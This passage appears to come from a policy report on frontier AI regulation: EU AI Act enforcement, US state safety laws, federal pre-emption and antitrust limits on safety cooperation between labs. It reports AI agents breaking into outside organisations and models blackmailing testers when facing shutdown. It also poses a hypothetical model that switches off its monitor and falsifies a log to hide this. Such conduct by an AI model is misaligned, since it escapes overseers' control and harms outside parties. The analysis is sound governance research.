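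The public doesn't know how often the AI Office passes on such warnings. If it doesn't pass them on, the Act will let one regulator learn a lot about every lab without helping the labs learn about each other.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The enforcement powers took effect just after the AI break-ins of July 2026, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

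On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. The tone had hardened by 11 September, when a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

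In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

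The Commission may not have the legal power to pursue these cases, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the escapes happened during such testing. The voluntary code covers a model's whole life, including development, so if the lawyers are right, it covers more than the law it is supposed to explain. The Act would then be weakest at the stage when a lab is most likely to lose control of a new model.

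Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. Even a €600 million fine deters little if the Office rarely notices violations.

There is little sign so far that enforcement has made the labs less cooperative, but it is too early to know whether companies that volunteered documents and then received formal demands will volunteer less next time.

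### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026, just before the Commission's new powers began, the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or controlling machinery.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own | August 2026 | December 2027 |
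| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Labels that computers can read in AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Frontier model duties | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the frontier model duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

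Competitiveness was a large part of the case for delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the Act, including its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission presented the Omnibus as a way to cut costs for European business. There were also practical reasons for delay. 高 notes that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance, which they were due to do by the previous August. Companies were still waiting for the technical standards they needed in order to comply.

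The frontier duties survived, and one reason may be that delaying them would have done little for European competitiveness. Thousands of European companies use or sell high-risk systems, while the frontier rules fall mainly on a few American firms. This fits Oatley and Nabors's argument about bank capital, that politicians prefer rules whose costs fall on foreigners. It can't be the whole explanation, because the frontier rules had already applied for a year, most of the companies concerned had signed the code, and the rules were much closer than the high-risk ones to what labs already did.

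### Testing the Brussels effect

Many supporters of the Act expect it to shape AI well beyond Europe. *International Governance*, a chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes two forms of this "Brussels effect". Companies may apply EU rules everywhere because one global standard is cheaper than several, or other governments may copy the rules. Companies must comply with the Act to sell in a large market, and the same kind of condition was the main advantage that helped the bank capital rules spread.

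The effect should be strongest for work that a lab does once per model, such as testing for biological risk or protecting the weights, because the lab can't limit that work to Europe. It should be weakest for anything a company can switch on by country, such as a label or a filter.

There is some evidence of the first form. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has set out how its safety work matches the code. The testing nonprofit METR (2025) published a template for company safety frameworks that draws mainly on the code, so a new lab that uses it will adopt much of the European approach wherever it operates. But OpenAI describes its EU duties in a document separate from its global framework. In February 2026, about seven months after the code appeared, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, so signing the code didn't stop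 it from loosening its worldwide policy.

It is harder to tell whether other governments have copied the Act. California and New York also require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also sets a computing threshold for safety duties. But company frameworks came before all of these laws and influenced several of them, including the EU's, so the laws may be similar because they drew on the same frameworks.

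Companies can also avoid the rules by keeping their models out of the EU. In 2024 Meta chose not to release some image-handling models there, blaming unpredictable regulation, though its main dispute was over privacy law, not the AI Act. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations for reasons unrelated to European rules, but this also left European organisations without access. The Act's power over a model depends on the developer wanting to sell it in Europe, and a lab could use its most dangerous model internally for months before offering it there.

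The US government is the largest obstacle to other countries copying the EU's approach. The Trump administration criticised the code when the Commission confirmed it in August 2025, and opposes international regulation of AI because it says regulation harms innovation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen replied that good rules build the trust innovation needs, and promised to keep seeking an international agreement. The EU also supports a plan by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 more countries, to create an international monitor for AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was hoping for a global deal after the American midterm elections.

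## State laws and federal pre-emption in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Its binding safety rules for frontier developers come from three states. The Trump administration and some members of Congress want to override such laws through federal pre-emption, in which national law displaces state law.

### Three similar laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gave the RAISE Act its present form. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, followed in July 2026.

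All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of the three laws' threshold. A developer of a covered model counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
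| What large developers publish | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | The same | The same, plus an audit report |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
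| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Large developers must also send state officials confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. But only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these duties.

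Even for large developers, the penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just counts as large, while the EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million. New York may still be the strictest supervisor, because it puts its AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, charges large developers for the office's costs, and lets the office write further rules.

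### One incident under three laws

Suppose a large developer is using a new model internally in March 2028. The model switches off part of the system that monitors it and falsifies a log to hide this. By 3 March, staff have good reason to believe that this happened and that it makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An internal investigation confirms it on 10 March.

In Illinois, the company must report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general by 6 March, because the 72 hours start when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief. New York's law uses the same test but also refers to 72 hours from a "determination", so the company's lawyers might argue that the deadline is 13 March. California allows 15 days from discovery, which makes the deadline 18 March, or 25 March if discovery means the confirmed finding.

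The reports are exempt from public records laws. Officials may pass them to other parts of government, but none of the laws sets up a way to warn other labs. They might first learn of the problem ten months later, from the states' anonymised annual reports due in January 2029. New York's office could shorten this delay, since it can write rules covering "sharing plans and protocols".

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A model's escape counts if the model kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. If the OpenAI agents that hacked outside companies in July 2026 did none of these things,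 SB 53 didn't require a report.

### Why the laws mostly require disclosure

Legislators in California and New York first tried to do more. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have created a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations became the basis for SB 53. In an analysis, the California State Assembly called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach".

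Much the same happened in New York. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 banned releases that would create an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). But Hochul had complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended version follows California's law instead.

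Hochul had a point, because a ban on unreasonable risk requires someone to decide what is unreasonable, and experts don't agree on how to measure the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce this uncertainty. They also warn that a law that applied only to models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

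Disclosure laws are also easier to pass. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The laws go beyond disclosure in one respect by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer promises to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, the state can fine it for breaking the promise. But the developer can change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A competitor clause is part of the framework, so a developer that meets the clause's conditions can legally relax its safeguards.

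### What disclosure does for cooperation

Labs can now read more about each other's practices sooner, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its risk summaries by the day it releases a model. For a model above the threshold, the law would now forbid a report as late as Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, unless Google could show that an "experimental" release fell under the exemption for releases made mainly for evaluation.

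The summaries must cover the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. These disclosures should help labs agree on common standards and make it harder for a company to justify weak safeguards by exaggerating its rivals' carelessness. But companies can redact trade secrets and security details, and rivals never see the summaries about internal models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden internal progress makes pacing hard to sustain, and these laws reveal little of that progress to competitors.

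These laws may also make companies write less. A company that fears a fine has a reason to avoid precise promises, which are easier to break than vague ones. OpenAI's choice to keep its legal duties in a separate document may just be tidy drafting, but it also helps the company argue that its more ambitious promises aren't legally binding. The 72-hour deadlines similarly give engineers a reason not to write down early suspicions, since doing so may start the countdown.

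Some provisions work against this. New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail"; California does not. All three laws ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but make an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. California and Illinois also protect safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

Illinois adds outside auditors, who will see unredacted documents and report on whether the company has substantially complied, but won't judge whether its framework is strict enough. The company may ban note-taking and make auditors work on its premises, much as a chemical plant can restrict inspectors under managed access. The company can also redact the auditors' report before the state sees it.

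Qualified auditors may be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the labs. If a few firms audit every lab, they can compare rivals' practices, but confidentiality terms may stop them from sharing what they learn.

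There is little evidence about compliance so far, because only California's law was in force during 2026. In February a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. The case shows that outsiders can use a published framework to hold a company to its commitments, and that publishing a detailed one exposes the company to such allegations.

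### The fight over pre-emption

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq. In the order, he warned of "50 discordant" state standards. A president can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to pass a law pre-empting it. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

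Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to pre-empt state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a renewed Republican attempt in November 2025. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released draft House legislation. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

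In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information until 2035. This extension would directly support safety cooperation.

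House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September, dozens of AI bills were before Congress (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Senate talks on a bill with mandatory reviews and pre-emption stalled later that month. Democrats did well in the November elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

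State laws on frontier safety haven't split into the fifty different regimes that supporters of pre-emption argue would slow American companies while Chinese ones pull ahead. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois copied most of it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the result as "essentially a national framework". A lab can satisfy most of the three laws by writing one framework and reporting incidents within 72 hours. These requirements don't stop it from training its next model, so they can't reduce the United States' lead by much.

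The argument is stronger as a warning about the future. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that even states with the same threshold could count computing power differently, for example by including failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data, so one state could cover a model that another exempts. A large state that banned a release could also end up deciding for the whole country, since a lab might not want to release the model only in the other states. Laws on how people use AI are a bigger burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill that might have required an employer to write a risk plan before advertising a job on social media.

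Opponents reply that removing state laws without a national rule would leave no binding domestic rules. The federal review created in June 2026 is voluntary, so American labs would be bound only by foreign rules such as the EU's. This objection is decisive against a moratorium with no national rule, but not against the House draft, whose audits would be more frequent than those in Illinois. Even so, three years is a long time to stop states from responding to new dangers, given that no AI company had published a safety framework three years before the draft appeared.

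The state laws also include a way to avoid duplication without pre-emption. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its whole law if that rule also requires audits.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published two days before the House draft, proposes "reverse federalism". States would work out a common approach, Congress would turn it into national law, and that law would displace state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still legislate on other matters, such as protecting young people.

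The federal law would require risk evaluations, published frameworks, security for unreleased model weights and annual audits. CAISI would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. An underfunded CAISI would therefore not delay releases, but it might do very little testing.

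OpenAI's proposal would address the objection that pre-emption leaves a gap, as long as Congress passes the new duties together with the pre-emption clause. But it might require less than the state laws in one respect. It calls for reports of incidents involving "deployed models", while the state laws also cover internal use, where a lab is likely to lose control of a model first. OpenAI also wants outside assessors to examine internal use periodically, but periodic assessments can't replace incident reports within 72 hours.

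The blueprint also calls for legal certainty so that developers can share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. The state laws provide no such protection for contact between rivals.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, in which a law applies to companies that meet some condition, whatever model they are building. Their example of a condition is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the proposal.

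Some argue that training compute has become a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some risks, such as a spy on the staff or a stolen research secret, also don't come from any single model. Bank supervisors watch the whole firm for similar reasons. A company could report at regular intervals instead of only at each release, which would reveal more about its unreleased models.

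The state laws already mix the two approaches, since their main duties depend on both a model's compute and its developer's revenue. Switching to a spending test could bring in new competitors that have no customers yet. For example, a start-up that raises $3 billion and spends it on training before earning any revenue isn't a large developer under the state laws, but would be one under a $1 billion spending test.

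Companies below the spending threshold would have no duties, not even the incident reports that the states now require of smaller frontier developers. This would protect small firms from compliance costs and reduce the pressure on them to merge with larger ones. But an efficient lab that got close to the frontier on $300 million a year could, like the outsider in the two-lab game, skip precautions its larger rivals had to take.

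Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers. They are less worried that a large company would split itself up to stay below the threshold, because courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and because there are so few companies at the frontier that a split would be obvious.

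## Safety agreements between AI companies and antitrust law

The state laws don't protect labs that talk to each other about safety, so those conversations have to comply with antitrust law. In September 2026 four subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down.

### What the labs already do together

The main channel between labs is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) nor any start-up is a member.

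In March 2025 the members agreed to share information on three subjects, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and corrupted training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models, and the signs that reveal them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

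These subjects don't include prices, customers or release dates, the topics that would worry a competition authority most. The agreement also doesn't call for labs to disclose how close they are to their next model. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of information could increase the risk. A warning about a new capability may still reveal some of this information.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and tested each other's models. Each ran its own internal tests on models the other had already released, with some outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published the results that August.

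Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help testers who posed as criminals or terrorists. Models from both companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in artificial scenarios where they faced shutdown. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their developer's instructions well but were weaker than o3 against some jailbreaks. On questions designed to elicit made-up answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

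Each lab learned something from tests it hadn't designed, but the tests covered only models that customers were already using. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may explain why the labs left out unreleased models. The labs also had a commercial reason not to show a rival their next product. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said safety testing could continue.

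Since at least April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to share signs of distillation by Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A company that spreads its accounts over three labs may look unremarkable to each of them. The labs could compare where accounts connect from and how they behave. They could also compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. This would let them check whether several labs had received the same prompt, without showing each other what customers typed.

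But Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it. Their caution has some basis. If three labs agreed to cut off the same customer, a court might call it a group boycott, which can be illegal whatever the reason for it. The labs' cooperation on distillation is directed against Chinese labs, so it brings American rivals closer together but does nothing for safety cooperation with China.

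### How the law treats an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts don't read this literally, since almost any contract restrains somebody. They work through the following steps:

1. Decide whether there was an agreement. A company that slows down alone doesn't violate section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.
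2. Decide whether the agreement belongs to a type that is illegal per se, or in itself. Competitors that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually lose at this step, and the court won't listen to their reasons.
3. Otherwise, apply the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer with benefits to competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefits, or that the harm outweighs them.

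Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses, and any one of the companies in the agreement may have to pay the whole amount. Violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act is also a crime, though prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for secret cartels.

The Supreme Court left little room for a safety argument in the third step when it decided *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap, dangerous structures. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so a company can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition is bad. The Court added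 that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

The ruling doesn't make every safety agreement illegal. If two labs jointly fix a flaw that lets hackers take over users' accounts, both products improve, which is a benefit to competition. It is harder to claim that benefit for a safeguard against biological weapons, because most of the people it protects aren't customers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. That's possible, but a lab that relied on it would risk years of litigation.

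### From a shared warning to an agreed slowdown

Sharing a vulnerability carries the least antitrust risk. If Anthropic tells OpenAI and Google about a jailbreak that works on all their models, each company still decides for itself what to do, and none has promised to sell less or charge more. The risk increases if the warning includes details of unreleased products or launch dates, so it would be sensible to leave those out.

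A common test is also fairly safe, because labs that use the same test can compete for the best score. The danger is that some labs will design the test to make a rival look bad. A similar abuse led to *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). An executive at a leading manufacturer of boiler safety devices helped arrange an unfavourable interpretation of the society's safety code, and the company's salespeople used it to cast doubt on a newcomer's product. The Supreme Court held the society liable. If the AI tests cover unreleased models, the labs would do better to give those models to an outside evaluator than to each other.

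A common release standard can keep a product off the market. For example, labs might agree not to release any model that fails a test for biological risks until its safeguards improve. Safety standards in other industries have similar effects, and courts usually judge them under the rule of reason. The labs' legal position would be stronger if the standard rested on technical evidence, applied equally to everyone, and left each lab free to exceed it.

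Lawyers disagree about when safety cooperation between AI companies creates antitrust risk. When Anthropic gave selected companies, including Google and Microsoft, early access to its Mythos model for defensive work, some antitrust experts said the coalition risked violating section 1 of the Sherman Act, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. This seems overstated as long as Anthropic alone decides who gets its model. The concern would be much more serious if several labs agreed to restrict their releases in the same way, which Just Security says could resemble a limit on output.

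An agreed slowdown is the riskiest of all. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops working on it and notifies the others. They pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how the labs commit themselves:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. But a lab that pauses alone may achieve little.
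- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. One lab's failure would still hold back another lab's product.
- If the labs sign an agreement with each other, a court may treat it as a limit on output and refuse to hear any justification.

To make a pause credible, the labs need clear terms, notices, inspections and some penalty for cheating. A plaintiff would use these same features to prove in court that an agreement exists. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain each other only if they see each other's progress soon enough. Cartel members need to monitor each other for the same reason.

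Even a promise to help a rival can raise antitrust problems. OpenAI's charter says that if a careful project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI could decide by itself to stop competing, but Felstead points out that the other company would presumably have to consent to the assistance, which would create an agreement between them.

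### What carmakers did with pollution technology

Judges and regulators have seen companies use shared public-interest work to avoid competing. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had restrained competition in equipment to reduce air pollution. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to pool their research and share patents without royalties, terms that sound beneficial in themselves.

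The government alleged that the carmakers had used the arrangement to ensure that none of them installed the equipment before the others. It said they agreed in 1964 to tell California that exhaust controls couldn't be ready before the 1967 model year. After California approved devices made by outside suppliers, the carmakers found that they could have the controls ready for the 1966 model year. They settled the case in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to conspire to delay such equipment.

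The European Commission brought a similar case against German carmakers. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies discussed the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could go between refills. They could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but they assured each other that none of them would compete to do so. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it revealed the cartel.

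A legal minimum didn't prevent this collusion, and it gave the companies an obvious level to agree on. Rival AI labs could do the same with a safety standard by agreeing that nobody will spend more on testing than it requires. The law therefore ought to distinguish between labs that agree on a minimum and labs that agree not to exceed it. The Commission made a roughly similar distinction when it told the carmakers that they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss the liquid's quality and develop dosing software together.

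Companies also have some reason to fear how governments use antitrust law. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and closed it a few months later without bringing a case. A lab that defies an administration on safety might face a similar investigation.

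### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The case rests on a single claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

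The plaintiffs' evidence comes almost entirely from public statements. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for industry-wide coordination on pace. Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together for several weeks. The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July.

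Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the labs knew the law might forbid their plan, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

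The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety worries are fake, and they don't need to, because after *Professional Engineers* a sincere fear of competition isn't a defence. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, sounds as alarmed about AI as anyone at the labs. In a statement quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, he said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control safety.

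The claim for damages is unusual because no price went up. The plaintiffs say that subscribers pay for continuing improvements, so an agreement that slows improvement gives them less for the same money. If the agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less, the overcharge would be $1 a month per subscriber. For ten million subscribers, that is $120 million a year, or $360 million once damages are tripled. But the plaintiffs would have to prove the 5%, which means estimating how good the models would have become without the agreement.

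The timing is an even bigger problem, because models take months to develop and the plaintiffs concede that an agreement made in September hasn't yet affected any product. They argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run by at least six weeks might give them more concrete evidence. Anthropic would presumably answer that it acted alone, which is lawful.

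They also have to show there was an agreement. Four executives who publicly endorse an idea haven't necessarily promised each other anything, and these four didn't say how much each company would slow down, for how long or who would check. Lehane's remark is better evidence, but companies can work together for weeks on common tests without agreeing to slow down. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, since Lehane didn't name it and it isn't in the Forum.

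If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the judge will have to decide whether it is illegal in itself. The companies can argue that courts automatically condemn only the types of agreement they know well, and that slowing research isn't the same as selling less of a product. The plaintiffs would reply that customers are buying the improvements.

By the beginning of October, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but no court had approved the case as a class action. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December 2026.

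The suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails. Executives have seen plaintiffs use their public statements as evidence, and their lawyers will probably tell them to say less. That would be bad for everyone else, because open discussions about pacing are much easier to supervise than private ones.

### The request for an exemption

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The "moat" in the title is business slang for anything that keeps competitors away from an established company. The request Law360 describes is much broader than Amodei's public proposal of a waiver for certain conversations.

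Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already given his personal view on 15 September. He said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Regulation can keep new competitors out, and an exemption can let the existing ones stop competing, so the combination would benefit the companies that already lead.

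Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but how far it applies depends on what the companies ask for. A rule that covers only the largest developers does little to keep start-ups out. Letting labs share jailbreaks doesn't help them raise prices, but letting them set a common pace might.

It is also unclear how much of the obstacle is legal. Just Security reports that lab employees often cite their own lawyers' fears as a central reason for not cooperating more. The article was written by people who helped develop the idea for an exemption bill, so it isn't neutral, though it acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries play a part. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Forum has shared vulnerabilities since 2025 without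 an exemption, so antitrust law can't be preventing the simplest kind of cooperation. It is a much better explanation for why companies haven't acted jointly against distillation or made binding agreements on release.

### Guidance from the agencies

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had given companies some reassurance. The guidelines, issued in 2000, described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies normally wouldn't challenge. One covered joint research if there were at least three other comparable, independent research efforts. A project that included all five main American labs might not have qualified unless the agencies counted Chinese labs among the other efforts.

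Ferguson voted against withdrawing the guidelines, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked for more certainty about standards and safety testing, among other things.

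*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, proposed starting from a protection for information sharing that the agencies created for healthcare in 1996. That protection applied to surveys of prices and costs if a third party collected the data, at least five providers took part and the data was more than three months old. AI labs would need something different, because a warning about a jailbreak is nearly useless after three months. ITIF does recommend going further than the 1996 protection for kinds of sharing that are clearly harmless.

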